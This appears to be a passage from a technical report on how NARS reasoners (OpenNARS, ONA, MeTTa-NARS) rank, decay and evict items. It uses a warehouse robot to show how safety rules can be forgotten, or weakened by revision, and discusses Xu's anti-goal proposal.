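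| Bag | 222 draws | 2,222 draws |
| Even lottery | 1,000 draws | 1,000 draws |

The even lottery would cut a faded rule's wait by more than half, but it would slow the robot's response to anything urgent. If a person has just stepped into the aisle and the concept *person* has risen to 0.9, the robot would need more than four times as many draws to reach that concept.

### What happens when a bag is full

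Eviction is deterministic. When a full bag receives an item with a new key, the program removes the item with the lowest priority.

A new item can also be discarded. The insertion routine in *Class Bag* returns an "overflow" item, which suggests that the program compares the new item with those already in the bag. If the new item has the lowest priority, it would be discarded. The same could happen to an item that the program has just used. While that item is outside the bag, a new one can take its place, and the used item then returns to a full bag with a lower priority than before.

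Because the bag groups items into levels by priority, the item it evicts may not be the one with the very lowest priority. To find that item, the program would have to search the lowest occupied level's list. *Class Bag* instead lists a method that takes an item from one end of a level's list. If eviction uses that method, the choice among items on the same level still isn't random, but it depends on their position in the list rather than their exact priority. In a ten-level bag, an item with priority 0.09 could be removed before one with priority 0.01.

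The number of items with lower priority than a safety rule can matter more than the rule's own priority. Suppose the concept *aisle* has 100 term-links, with the link to the warehouse rule at priority 0.24 and 12 others lower. If new links keep arriving with priorities above 0.24 and nothing else changes, the first 12 push out the lower links and the thirteenth pushes out the link to the rule. That link's priority stays at 0.24 until it is removed, so an engineer monitoring only that number would get no warning. In practice, other links will decay below 0.24 in the meantime and be discarded first, which gives the rule more time.

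Chance affects eviction indirectly, because the draws determine which items the program uses, and use leads to both decay and rewards. Two robots with the same rule and slightly different histories can therefore have different items at the bottom when their bags fill up.

What the robot loses depends on which bag overflows. If the program discards the term-link, the belief stays in memory, but the concept *aisle* no longer leads to it. In the 3.1.0 design, the belief is stored in the concept named after the whole statement, so that concept needs its own place among the 80,000. If the program evicts that concept, the belief is lost too, even if *person* and *aisle* both remain. *Package nars.storage* explains that the program can delete a concept but keep its term. It removes the term only when no other term links to it, so finding the words of a safety rule in memory doesn't prove that the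 rule is still there.

Wang and colleagues expect task-links to use up their budgets sooner or later and disappear, and many term-links to stay in the middle range of their bags and form the core meaning of a concept. The link to a rarely used rule is unlikely to become part of that core. *A General Theory of Intelligence* acknowledges that the system forgets low-priority beliefs even though it may need them later.

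### The belief and goal tables inside a concept

A concept that stays in memory can still lose beliefs and goals, because it keeps them in tables of limited length. The Prolog port allows 28 beliefs, 7 goals and 5 questions per concept.

These limits are less severe than they look, because all the beliefs in one table have the same content and differ in their truth-values, evidence or time. The robot can keep only 28 versions of the statement "if a person is in the aisle, driving is dangerous", but it can know far more than 28 things about people in aisles. Likewise, it can keep only seven versions of one goal, such as keeping the aisle clear, but it can have many different goals in other concepts.

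Wang and colleagues keep several versions of a belief, even though the revision rule can merge their evidence, partly because a reasoner must not count the same evidence twice. If the best-supported version shares evidence with the current task, the system needs another that doesn't. Beliefs with very high confidence also tend to combine evidence for and against, which makes them poor guides to action. Some kinds of inference, such as analogy, use one-sided beliefs by design.

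OpenNARS selects entries from the tables in rank order, without a draw. *Class Concept*, the page documenting the code for concepts, describes a method that sorts a table by rank and removes redundant or low-ranking entries. When a task needs a belief, another method goes down the table and returns the first one that qualifies. Wang and colleagues explain that a bag would be unsuitable here because each request happens only once, so there is no processing time to share out.

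For beliefs, *Class BudgetFunctions* bases the rank on confidence and originality. Originality depends on the length of the belief's stamp, the record of the pieces of evidence behind it. The page gives no formula, but the 3.1.0 design has a similar measure called directness:

n = b^(−r)

Here b is the number of pieces of evidence and r is a system parameter. With r = 1, a rule entered by an operator has a directness of 1, and a belief that merges two inputs has a directness of 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that the rank is the plain average of confidence and directness. The operator's rule, with the default confidence of 0.9, would score 0.95. A version that merged it with a second, equally strong input would have a higher confidence, about 0.947, but would score 0.72. The original would rank higher, so directness could help preserve what the operator entered.

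Goals almost certainly follow the same ranking. *Class Concept* lists a single method for adding entries to both tables and describes it as handling "beliefs/goals" together. Both this method and the only ranking function in *Class BudgetFunctions* take a judgment as input, but the ranking function can work on goals too, since a desire-value also includes a confidence. The documentation doesn't explicitly link the method to the ranking function, so the link would have to be confirmed in the source code. Wang and colleagues are clearer about the newer design, writing that the desire table should get the same treatment as the belief table.

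On this reading, a goal's rank in its table depends on how much evidence supports the desire and how direct that evidence is, not on the strength of the desire or the goal's priority. Entering a safety goal with priority 1.0 therefore helps it in the bags but not in the table. A version of the goal with a weaker desire, at a frequency of 0.5, would rank as high as one with a frequency of 1 if both had the same confidence and originality.

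For OpenNARS 3.1.0, Wang and colleagues propose a different ranking that combines confidence, sharpness, directness and recentness. Sharpness would fix the problem with the half-hearted goal, whose sharpness is 0. Recentness would lower the ranking of old rules. If all four factors counted equally, an operator's rule from the first day, with a recentness of 0, would score 0.70, while the merged version from the earlier example would score about 0.85 if it were brand new. Losing the original would do little harm, since the merged version includes its evidence, unless the newer versions contradicted the rule.

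The proposal also uses rank mainly to decide which beliefs stay in the table. The system would consider every remaining belief for each task and pass on only those whose expectations differ enough.

### Input buffers in OpenNARS 3.1

A rule can also disappear before it reaches memory. In the older Java version, some tasks first wait in a buffer, which *Class TaskBuffer* describes as a bag of new tasks that contain new terms. A rule containing a new term, such as the name of a newly built loading bay, would have to be drawn from this bag, and could be evicted first if the bag were full. *Package nars.storage* mentions a second buffer for tasks that the program processes immediately.

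The 3.1.0 design replaces this with a series of buffers. Input arrives through channels, each handling one type of source, such as Narsese text, a database or a group of sensors. Conclusions from the system's reasoning go into an internal-experience buffer. Tasks compete within each channel and within the internal-experience buffer. The winners move to an overall-experience buffer, where they compete again to enter memory.

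Each buffer is a bag with a time limit. By default, a task may stay for twice the system's "duration", the period that counts as the present moment. The program then deletes it without further processing. With the Prolog port's duration of 5 cycles, the limit would be 10 cycles. The overall buffer should allow more time, since it has to combine events from different senses.

Suppose an operator enters a safety rule while the text channel is busy. New arrivals keep the buffer at 25 tasks with equal priorities, and the program draws one task per cycle. The rule has a 4% chance of being drawn in each cycle and a 34% chance of being drawn within 10 cycles. In the other 66% of cases it expires, and its durability and quality make no difference because it never reached memory. Even if the rule is drawn, it must still be selected from the overall buffer to enter memory. An operator should therefore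 check that a rule has reached memory after entering it.

The buffers also create new items that compete with those already there. When the program selects a task, it can combine it with every other task in the buffer to form compound events, such as "the light turned red and then the door closed", which is how the system detects patterns in time. These compounds go back into the buffer, where most soon lose out to simpler items because they are so complex. Wang and colleagues let designers switch this function off for channels that don't need it, such as a knowledge-base channel.

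A task can bypass selection in the buffers if the system creates it through a mental operation, which is an action on the system's own reasoning. The operations *believe* and *want* send a judgment or a goal directly to memory with a high priority, but it still has to compete with everything else there.

The program also divides its attention among the channels, the buffers and memory. It visits them in turn, taking more steps where the tasks it recently handled had a higher average priority. In Wang and colleagues' example, an average above 0.9 gives three steps per visit, and an average below 0.2 gives none. Taken literally, this rule could make the program ignore a sensor that rarely reports anything important. If the program takes no tasks from a channel, the channel's average cannot rise, and a report of a person in the aisle could expire unread. The design lets the system observe a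 channel deliberately, but the system first needs a reason to do so.

The program could also make its choice of a belief more sensitive to context by taking several term-links from a bag and favoring those that lead to high-priority concepts. This would help the warehouse rule if the sight of a person had already activated the rule's concept. Wang and colleagues plan to move inactive concepts to disk, with separate priority thresholds for moving and deleting them. An inactive rule could then stay on disk for a while after losing its place in main memory. The disk store would have a fixed capacity too, because processing time would otherwise have no upper limit.

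Work on the main OpenNARS code seems to have stopped about five months after this design appeared, so the code may lack the buffers or the new table ranking.

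## How ONA ranks and evicts events and concepts

ONA uses the same logic as OpenNARS, but it has no bags, and its items have no durability or quality of their own. In the design that Hammer and Lofthouse published in 2020, the program selects events deterministically, taking the highest-ranked ones from a queue of limited length, and applies the same decay rates to all of them. An operator therefore can't make a safety rule fade more slowly than a sensor reading by giving the rule a high durability.

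An event consists of a term, a truth-value, an occurrence time, a priority and a stamp. It can express a belief, such as "a person is in aisle 4", or a goal, such as "keep aisle 4 clear". Unlike OpenNARS, ONA selects the event first, and the event determines which concepts take part. This approach comes from ALANN, an earlier NARS by Lofthouse.

ONA keeps its items in two stores:

| | Cycling events queue | Concept memory |
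| --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Input and derived events | Concepts, with their beliefs and implications |
| Ranking | Priority | Usefulness |
| Evicted when full | The event with the lowest priority | The least useful concept |

The OpenNARS project wiki compares the queue to short-term memory and the concept store to long-term memory. The two use separate scores, so a concept's priority can fall close to 0 without bringing the concept closer to eviction. In an OpenNARS bag, a single number determines both priority and eviction.

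### The queue of events

Each working cycle of the 2020 design has six steps:

1. The program takes a fixed number of the highest-priority events from the queue.
2. It uses new belief events to build implications, which are predictions of the form "a leads to b".
3. It processes new goal events, either by carrying out an operation or by deriving subgoals.
4. It combines the selected events with beliefs from related, high-priority concepts.
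5. It lowers the priority of events and concepts to reflect the passing of time.
6. It returns the selected events to the queue with a further reduction for having been used.

Both reductions multiply an event's priority by a global parameter below 1. At a hypothetical setting of 0.99 per cycle, an unused event with priority 1 would fall to about 0.37 after 100 cycles and to 0.01 after about 460. ONA has no floor for event priority like the one quality provides in OpenNARS.

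ONA lowers the priority of all waiting events by the same factor, so any two keep their order unless the program uses one of them. In OpenNARS, by contrast, a durable item can start behind an urgent one and overtake it later.

Every input event starts with priority 1. An operator's warning and a routine reading from a shelf sensor therefore enter the queue as equals, and the older of the two falls behind. For a derived event, the priority is a product of four factors:

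priority = p(event) × p(concept) × e × 1/log₂(1 + n)

Here p(event) is the priority of the event that triggered the inference, and p(concept) is the priority of the concept that supplied the belief. If the inference follows an implication, the truth expectation of that implication replaces p(concept). The variable e is the expectation of the conclusion, calculated as in OpenNARS, and n is the number of nodes in the tree that stores the conclusion.

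Suppose the event "robin → bird" has priority 1 and meets the belief "bird → animal" in a concept with priority 0.8. The conclusion "robin → animal" has frequency 1 and confidence 0.81, so its expectation is 0.905. The conclusion's tree has three nodes (two words and the arrow), which makes the last factor 0.5. It enters the queue with a priority of 0.8 × 0.905 × 0.5, or about 0.36. An equally well-supported conclusion with seven nodes would get 0.24, and one with fifteen nodes 0.18. Conditions and exceptions add nodes, so they make a derived rule less competitive, as in OpenNARS.

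None of these factors is above 1, and the expectation is always below 1, so a derived event ranks below its parent at that moment and below any fresh input. Hammer and Lofthouse want this because it means all priorities sink towards 0 when no input arrives, so the system is ready for new work after a busy period.

In a robot that never stops receiving input, the same property can keep derived events from being processed. Suppose the program selects one event per cycle and the sensors deliver one new event per cycle. The new event is always at the top, so the program never selects a conclusion, whereas a bag would still draw one occasionally. Hammer and Lofthouse say that balancing input and derivations is difficult. For now, they let input events, and the sequences the program builds from them, pass into concept memory ahead of derivations, and they expect this may not be the final solution.

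Hammer (2022) writes in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* that ONA can select only a minority of the statements in its queue, and that newer events of higher priority push out most of the rest.

A belief can survive this loss because its content can remain in concept memory, but a goal is less secure. Hammer and Lofthouse say that a concept stores a general ("eternal") belief, the latest event belief, a predicted event belief and a table of implications. They don't list goals. If that list is complete, a goal exists only while it is in the queue. If its priority is multiplied by 0.99 each cycle and must be at least 0.01 for it to return to the queue, a safety goal entered once would be gone after at most 460 cycles, which is less than five seconds at 10 milliseconds per cycle. A concern would therefore probably last longer as a belief than as a goal,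 the reverse of the usual case in OpenNARS.

### How an event activates a concept

Each event matches exactly one concept, the one with the same term, which the program finds through a hash table. If that concept does not exist, the program creates it. Otherwise, the program raises the concept's priority to the event's, unless it is already higher. The program also adds one to the concept's use count and records the current cycle as the time of last use. The concept's priority then decays at another global rate.

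When the warehouse robot detects a person in aisle 4, the report enters with priority 1. The concept named "a person is in aisle 4" therefore rises to 1, however long it has been idle. But a general rule about people in aisles has its own concept, and the report doesn't raise that concept's priority directly.

The program uses the rule's concept if it ranks high enough among the related ones. For general reasoning, it looks for concepts that share a term with the event, or that an implication connects to it, and uses only those above a priority threshold. It adjusts the threshold to keep the number of selected concepts close to a configured value. If that value is 20 and only a few related concepts are active, the threshold should drop enough to include a rule that has been idle for a long time. If the robot has just processed 50 reports about aisle 4, the program will probably leave the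 rule out.

The selection of operations for goals depends less on priority. The program compares the implications stored in the goal's concept, such as "if a person is ahead and the robot brakes, the person stays unharmed", by how strongly each supports its operation under current conditions. It then carries out the operation with the strongest support if that support exceeds a decision threshold. An implication that has been idle for a month can still be selected, as long as it remains in the table. According to Hammer, each outcome should have only a constant number of implications, with the weakest predictors removed to make room.

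### Usefulness

Concept memory ranks its contents by a score that combines how often and how recently the program used them:

raw usefulness = use count / (recency + 1)

usefulness = raw usefulness / (raw usefulness + 1)

Recency is the number of cycles since the last use, so a high recency means the last use was long ago. The lower formula maps the result into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order. Hammer and Lofthouse include the use count to capture the long-term quality of a concept, and the time of last use to give new concepts a chance.

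Suppose the warehouse robot has used a hazard concept 50 times but not in the last 10,000 cycles. Its raw score is 50/10,001, and its usefulness is about 0.005. Another concept, created when a new parcel arrived, has been used only once, 10 cycles ago. Its raw score is 1/11, and its usefulness is about 0.083, nearly 17 times as high.

If neither concept is used again, after t more cycles the hazard's raw score is 50/(10,001 + t) and the parcel's is 1/(11 + t), which are equal when t is about 193. The parcel therefore outranks the hazard only until the parcel has been idle for about 200 cycles. In general, a concept with k uses and a recency of R ranks below everything the program has used even once in the last R/k cycles.

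### When concept memory evicts a rarely used concept

A low rank isn't enough for eviction, since the program removes only the least useful concept. For the hazard to come last, every other place must belong to something more useful. Suppose that memory holds M concepts, that g new concepts arrive per cycle, and that each of them has one use and then lies idle. Memory would then contain the most recent arrivals, the oldest of them about M/g cycles old. The hazard falls below that oldest arrival, and so to the bottom, after about

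k × M / g

cycles without use. The number of past uses multiplies the time a concept can survive. With 10,000 places and cycles of 10 milliseconds, the limits are as follows:

| Past uses | 1 new concept per cycle | 10 new concepts per cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 cycles (under 2 minutes) | 1,000 cycles (10 seconds) |
| 5 | 50,000 cycles (about 8 minutes) | 5,000 cycles (50 seconds) |
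| 50 | 500,000 cycles (about 83 minutes) | 50,000 cycles (about 8 minutes) |

In the warehouse, a person appears in the robot's aisle about once every 50,000 cycles. If the operator enters the rule once and nothing else uses its concept, the robot loses the rule long before the first person appears, even at one new concept per cycle. If the concept was used 50 times during training, it can survive several such gaps at that rate, but at ten new concepts per cycle it lasts only about until the next person is due.

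These figures are rough. A working robot uses some concepts constantly, so they never come near the bottom of the ranking. If they fill 4,000 of the 10,000 places, only 6,000 remain for everything else, and the times in the table shrink by 40%. The times also shrink if new concepts are used several times before going idle. But many events in a familiar building will match existing concepts, so new ones may arrive at a rate well below one per cycle, which would lengthen the times.

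The score also depends on what counts as a use. Hammer and Lofthouse say the use count goes up when an event matches the concept. They don't mention any increase when the program takes a belief from the concept as the other premise of an inference. If there is none, a general rule could contribute to many conclusions without raising its concept's use count.

An implication has a different problem, because the program stores it in the concept of its outcome. A rule that driving towards a person leads to an injury would be stored in the injury concept. Injuries should almost never happen, so the robot uses that concept mostly when it predicts an injury, which it does only when it meets the dangerous situation. The robot therefore forgets the rule sooner in a warehouse that is better at keeping people and robots apart. Evicting the concept also removes every other implication in its table, so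 the robot could lose all it knows about the causes of injuries in a single eviction.

The usefulness score does not measure how bad an injury would be. A concept about a fatal accident and one about a torn parcel label get the same score if ONA has used them equally often and equally recently.

### What the published experiments measured

Hammer and Lofthouse tested ONA on several quite different tasks with the same default configuration. In three of them, the program had to draw on knowledge it had just received:

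- **Questions about shapes:** A neural network reported the type, fill and position of drawn shapes, and the program had to answer questions such as which shape was to the left of the unfilled circle. Over 10 trials it gave correct answers 80% of the time within 50 inference steps. Each trial involved 200 input events and lasted 9 seconds.
- **The toothbrush:** The program had to find a way to undo a screw without a screwdriver, given facts about various objects. It consistently found the solution, which is to melt a plastic toothbrush and reshape it, within 30 steps. OpenNARS often needed 100,000 or more.
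- **Switches:** After watching a user go to two switches and activate them, the program did the same with a switch it had not encountered before.

In the fourth test, ONA version 0.8.1 played Pong for 24 hours. It learned the game in under 10 seconds and hit the ball 156.6 times for every miss, a success rate of over 99%. In an earlier run of the same length, OpenNARS 3.0.2 took two minutes to learn and made 2.5 hits per miss, or about 71%, with some fluctuation in the first three hours. ONA had the harder task, since its ball moved about twice as fast and it had three operations instead of two.

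The Pong test shows that ONA can keep a skill for a day, but the program used that skill every few moments. The skill's concepts would have had very high use counts and a recency near 0, so they were not at risk of eviction. The concepts behind a rule about a rare hazard would be at greater risk, because they would have few uses and long gaps between them.

Hammer later compared ONA version 0.8.8 with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, which learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each method had ten runs of 10,000 steps per task:

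| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space Invaders | Hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot on a grid | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference between ONA and Q-learning is in Pong with a stop action. There, the bat keeps moving after a single "left" until the player stops it, so the result can depend on an earlier action as well as the latest one. Q-learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the result, and it never learned to use the stop. ONA failed to learn it in three of ten runs.

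Again, everything the program learned was always useful. Hammer also left out ONA's declarative reasoning, which handles general statements and knowledge supplied by people, because it would have made the comparison harder. An operator's safety rule would often be this kind of knowledge.

These experiments are good evidence that ONA learns quickly and acts competently, but they don't measure retention. To test retention, researchers would teach ONA a rule, leave the rule unused while thousands of unrelated events fill memory, then check whether the rule is still there and still affects behavior. The test could also check the formula for usefulness, which predicts roughly when such a rule should disappear.

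### Changes since 2020

Developers have changed ONA's control mechanism several times since the original paper. OpenNARS's *Releases*, the project's release notes, lists "improved concept usefulness" for version 0.8.7 and reports that it significantly improved the ability to learn and remember declarative knowledge, but gives no formula. The wiki, whose latest news item dates from August 2022, still describes usefulness as a function of use count and time of last use, so the new formula may use the same two inputs with different weights. The calculations above apply to the 2020 design, and an engineer would have to repeat them with the formula in the installed version's source code.

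The same release added a script that exports the most useful concepts to a file for later re-import. This helps move knowledge between systems, but the export could easily leave out a rarely used safety rule. An earlier entry in OpenNARS's *Releases*, for version 0.8.2, is more directly relevant because it mentions a mark that users can attach to statements "not to be forgotten".

Version 0.9.1 changed how goals compete. It introduced a layered priority queue, taken from Robert Wünsche's system 20NAR1, to balance resources among goals of different derivation depth. The need for it follows from how subgoals get their priorities. In Hammer's 2022 description, the program multiplies the parent goal's priority by the expectation of the subgoal's desire-value. Take an input goal with priority 1 and a desire-value of frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and assume that every implication on the way has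 the same truth-value:

| Derivation depth | Confidence | Expectation | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input goal | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.865 | 0.782 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.828 | 0.648 |

In a single ranked queue, a subgoal derived in three steps ranks below nearly every goal derived in fewer. This affects safety because the concrete action is often the last goal derived. If the robot derives "stay clear of the person" from "keep people unharmed", and then derives "brake now" from that, the braking goal has the lowest priority of the three. The new queue presumably has a separate layer for each derivation depth, so the braking goal would compete mainly with other goals at its own depth. Other goals at that depth, such as the steps of a parcel delivery, could still displace it.

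Hammer notes that newer versions no longer have the sliding window of recent events that the 2020 design used to detect sequences. A separate block for temporal inference replaces it and can also work with derived events. To make this efficient, version 0.9.2 added an index of recently selected concepts, so the program must select a concept before it can form temporal links between it and other concepts.

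In version 0.9.3, implication tables also hold declarative implications, which are if–then statements without a time order. An if–then safety rule would share a table with other statements about the same outcome. If that table also ranks its entries by truth expectation and has a limited length, better-supported statements could push the rule out while its concept stays in memory.

### MeTTa-NARS

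A related system separates its stores further. MeTTa is a programming language from the OpenCog Hyperon project, and Isaev (2024), in *NARS implementation in MeTTA*, describes a version of NARS written in it. (The ONA release notes also use the name "MeTTa-NARS", for an interface that lets MeTTa programs call the C version.) Isaev's system has four stores:

| Store | Capacity | What happens to items that don't fit |
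| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief events | 100 | Deletion |
| Goal events | 100 | Deletion |
| Attentional focus (the most active concepts) | 100 | Move to concept memory |
| Concept memory | 10,000 | Deletion, by how recently and how often used |

Goals have their own store here, so a flood of sensor reports cannot push them out. Sensor reports can still affect a belief's place in the focus, but a concept that loses its place there moves to the larger store and returns when a matching event arrives. The capacities are small partly because the language had no efficient sorted queue at the time, so the program has to search a store item by item to find the one with the highest priority.

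Priority also decays differently. An item with original priority p has a current priority of

p / (1 + elapsed cycles)

Priority drops from 1 to 0.1 in the first nine cycles, then takes another 90 to reach 0.01. Under this formula, waiting items can overtake each other, which they can't do in ONA. For example, an operator's warning that entered with priority 1 has fallen to 0.01 after 99 cycles, so a derived event that arrives then with priority 0.05 ranks above it. Five cycles later, the derived event has dropped to 0.0083 and the warning only to 0.0095, so the warning ranks higher again, unless the program has already deleted it. The original priority thus has a lasting effect, somewhat as quality does in OpenNARS.

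How the program uses a stored rule depends on the rule's form. For declarative reasoning, the program combines the selected event with all 100 concepts in the focus and does not use the rest of memory. A general belief that forklifts endanger pedestrians would have no effect while it is outside the focus. For decisions, the program searches both the focus and concept memory for implications that lead to the current goal. It would find "if a person is ahead and the robot brakes, the person stays unharmed" even after the implication had gone unused for a long time, as long as the goal of keeping people unharmed is active and concept memory has not yet deleted the implication.

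## How a safety rule is expressed in NARS, and how it can change while still stored

In MeTTa-NARS, a rule's form determines which stores the program searches for it. In any version of NARS, the form also determines whether the rule is in memory at all. The warehouse operators want their robot not to drive while a person is in the aisle, and they can express this in three ways:

- **As a belief:** if a person is in the aisle and the robot drives, harm follows.
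- **As a goal:** no harm occurs.
- **As a condition in the drive operation:** the code that starts the motors first checks for a person, and does nothing if it finds one.

| Form | Where it is | Can NARS forget it? | What new evidence can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | NARS memory | Yes | Its truth-value |
| Goal | NARS memory | Yes | Its desire-value |
| Condition in the operation | Ordinary program code | No | Nothing |

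The robot needs both the belief and the goal, because the belief lets it predict that driving will cause harm and the goal gives it a reason to prevent that harm. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) describes a car controlled by NARS that has two goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears on the road, the car combines the second goal with its beliefs about driving and braking, and derives the goals of braking and of not driving. If decay or eviction had removed those beliefs, the goal about pedestrians would still be in memory, but the car would derive nothing from it.

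The third form is outside the reasoner. *DriftScript* describes a system in which the reasoning engine chooses an operation and then calls a function that the engineer has written in an ordinary programming language. In one example, the function for an "unlock" operation opens the door only if a variable called "has_key" is true. That variable belongs to the Python program around the engine, so it has no NARS priority or truth-value, and even the command that clears the engine's whole memory would not change it.

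This check also affects what NARS learns. The function in the example reports back to the engine when the door has opened, but sends nothing when it refuses. When the expected result doesn't arrive, NARS could count this as evidence against its belief that unlocking the door gets it inside. A warehouse robot whose drive function refuses silently might likewise learn that driving is a poor way to deliver parcels. The robot would have better evidence to learn from if the function reported the refusal and its cause.

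### Xu's paradox

Xu's July 2026 paper shows that the goal form has a problem even if the system forgets nothing. His example is a system with a button, a light and a painful event called "hurt". It has two beliefs and one goal:

| Item | Frequency | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the light is on and the system presses, hurt follows | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| If the system presses, no hurt follows | 0.9 | 0.99 |
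| Goal: not hurt | 1.0 | 0.99 |

A sensible system wouldn't press while the light is on, and would see no need to press while it is off. Xu gets a different result from three assumptions that each look harmless. If A leads to C and the system wants C, it should want A. If A leads to C and the system wants to avoid C, it should avoid A. And "avoid hurt" means the same as the goal "not hurt", which is how NARS researchers have usually written it. (Xu used this convention himself as a co-author of the 2021 paper on goals.)

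While the light is off, the second belief and the goal together produce a goal to press. The standard deduction formula gives this new goal a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.88, so its expectation is 0.85. The system will press if its decision threshold is below 0.85, even though nothing would have hurt it anyway.

When the light comes on, the first belief gives the system a reason not to press, but only with a frequency of 0.7. The goal to press, which comes from the system's goal of not being hurt, still has a frequency of 0.9. The system may therefore press in the situation where pressing hurts it.

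The two beliefs are compatible. If pressing hurts only when the light is on, both are true when the light is on for one press in seven, since 0.7/7 = 0.1. The paradox gets worse as the danger gets rarer. Suppose a person is in the aisle on one drive in 1,000, and driving causes an injury 70% of the time when someone is there. Then 99.93% of drives end without an injury, and the goal "no injury" supports driving with a frequency of 0.9993.

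This is limited because NARS doesn't record everything that fails to happen. According to Xu, a negative observation usually comes from a failed anticipation, so most of the robot's evidence that no injury follows driving would come from drives on which it had predicted an injury. But an operator or a database could still supply the belief directly.

### Goals and anti-goals

Xu traces the paradox to the word "not". A desire-value measures how far an event leads to the desired state, D, and in these terms "not hurt" as a goal has two readings:

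- **(not hurt) ⇒ D.** The absence of hurt contributes to the desired state, so the system has a reason to do anything that leads to this absence.
- **hurt ⇒ (not D).** Hurt contributes to the opposite of the desired state, so the system has a reason against anything that leads to hurt.

The goal to press comes from the first reading, but an operator who enters a safety rule nearly always means the second. The first reading is right for some goals: a robot whose goal is for a door not to be closed should do whatever leaves it open.

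The second reading had no formal meaning in NAL, because D isn't a statement in memory and nobody had defined its negation. Xu defines "not D" and calls an event that leads to it an anti-goal. An anti-goal's strength is its aversion-value, which uses the same evidence as the desire-value with the positive and negative parts swapped. An aversion to hurt with frequency 1 is therefore the same as a desire for hurt with frequency 0. Anti-goals pass backward along beliefs as goals do, so if A leads to C, an anti-goal C produces an anti-goal A.

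With hurt as an anti-goal, the first belief and the sight of the light produce an anti-goal to press, with frequency 0.7 and confidence about 0.48. The second belief no longer produces a strong goal to press, but may still produce a weak one. In NAL, "no hurt follows pressing" with frequency 0.9 is equivalent to "hurt follows pressing" with frequency 0.1. Xu's rule turns this into an anti-goal to press with frequency 0.1 and confidence about 0.1. Swapping the positive and negative evidence gives a goal to press with frequency 0.9 and the same confidence. Its expectation is 0.54, compared with 0.85 before, so a system with a very low decision threshold could still press the button for no reason. Xu doesn't discuss this weak goal.

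An anti-goal alone can only stop the system from carrying out an operation. That is enough for a parked robot, but a moving robot also has to brake. Xu therefore adds a mental operation called "prevent", which turns the anti-goal "injury" into the goal "prevent injury", so the system can look for operations that achieve it.

To learn that an operation prevents something, the system needs to observe what happens both with and without the operation. In Xu's example, a machine in a hot room overheats when the fan is off but not when it is on. To learn the same about brakes, the robot would have to experience not braking for a person. That shouldn't happen outside a simulation, so operators would have to enter the belief themselves.

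A single rule in English has now become several items. The robot needs the anti-goal "injury", a belief that driving towards a person leads to injury, and a belief that braking prevents injury. Xu also writes the contrast rule as an item of knowledge attached to "prevent", with frequency 1 and confidence 0.99, instead of building it into the logic. He doesn't specify whether this attachment would protect the rule from eviction.

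### What the four case studies check

Xu wrote a minimal system to test the theory in four situations:

| Situation | What the operator enters | What the system learns | What it does under the light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act to get something | Goal: food | Pressing brings food | Presses |
| Refrain to avoid something | Anti-goal: hurt | Pressing brings hurt | Nothing |
| Act to prevent something | Anti-goal: hurt | Hurt comes unless it presses | Presses |
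| Refrain to keep something | Goal: food | Food comes unless it presses | Nothing |

Each run lasted 160 cycles. The system tried pressing and not pressing for the first 80, then acted on the goals and anti-goals it had derived. A score kept outside the system went up by one for each food event and down by one for each hurt. In the second half, the score kept rising in both food cases and nearly stopped falling in both hurt cases, as the theory predicts.

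Braking for a person corresponds to the third case, which takes the most steps. In Xu's illustrative numbers, an anti-goal has a confidence of 0.9. "Prevent hurt" gets the same confidence, the sequence of light and pressing gets 0.88, and the goal to press gets 0.79, which still gives an expectation of about 0.9. The extra steps therefore lower the expectation only slightly when the beliefs behind them are strong.

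Xu calls the cases deliberately minimal and doesn't offer them as a test of a full NARS. They show that the new rules derive the right operation when the system has one motivation and a handful of terms. There was no conflicting delivery goal, and there weren't many parcels competing for memory. The relations in his worked derivations all have a frequency of 1, so the cases don't repeat the paradox, which had mixed evidence of 0.7 and 0.9. Most of the "hurt" also occurred while the system was trying things out, which would be unacceptable if "hurt" meant an injured person.

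Xu contrasts his system with reinforcement learning, where a program may choose a harmful action because the alternatives look worse. The extended NARS stays idle unless an operation has enough support. That default suits a robot standing still, but it may be dangerous when the robot is already rolling towards someone.

### How new evidence changes a stored rule

Suppose the operators express the rule correctly and it never leaves memory. Its numbers can still change. They enter the belief that driving near a person leads to harm with the default truth-value, which stands for nine units of positive evidence. The robot then drives past people several times and nobody gets hurt. If this amounts to four units of contrary evidence, revision gives

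f = 9 / (9 + 4) ≈ 0.69

c = 13 / (13 + 1) ≈ 0.93

The confidence has gone up, and the expectation has gone down from 0.95 to 0.68. More uneventful drives continue the trend:

| Units of contrary evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

An engineer who only checked that the rule was present, or that its confidence was high, would see nothing wrong. (OpenNARS may keep the operators' original version in the same table, but the system won't necessarily use it.)

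The robot has learned correctly. If driving past a person causes an injury one time in a hundred, the correct frequency is 0.01, and a good learner should reach that value. The operators entered 1 because an injury is serious, but frequency only measures how often harm follows.

The seriousness of an injury is hard to express anywhere else. With a frequency of 0.01, even the strongest possible anti-goal "injury" produces an anti-goal to drive with a frequency of 0.01 and a confidence of about 0.01, which is almost no opposition. In standard decision theory, an engineer could multiply the 1% risk by a very large loss. But desire-values and aversion-values in NARS stop at 1, so neither can express that an injury is ten thousand times worse than a late parcel.

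Operators can avoid part of this problem by attaching the aversion to the event "driving while a person is in the aisle" instead of to harm. Uneventful drives then don't count as evidence against the aversion. But NARS also revises desire-values. According to Wang's lecture notes *NARS as an AGI*, each new goal, whether a user entered it or the system derived it, modifies the desire-value of the corresponding event.

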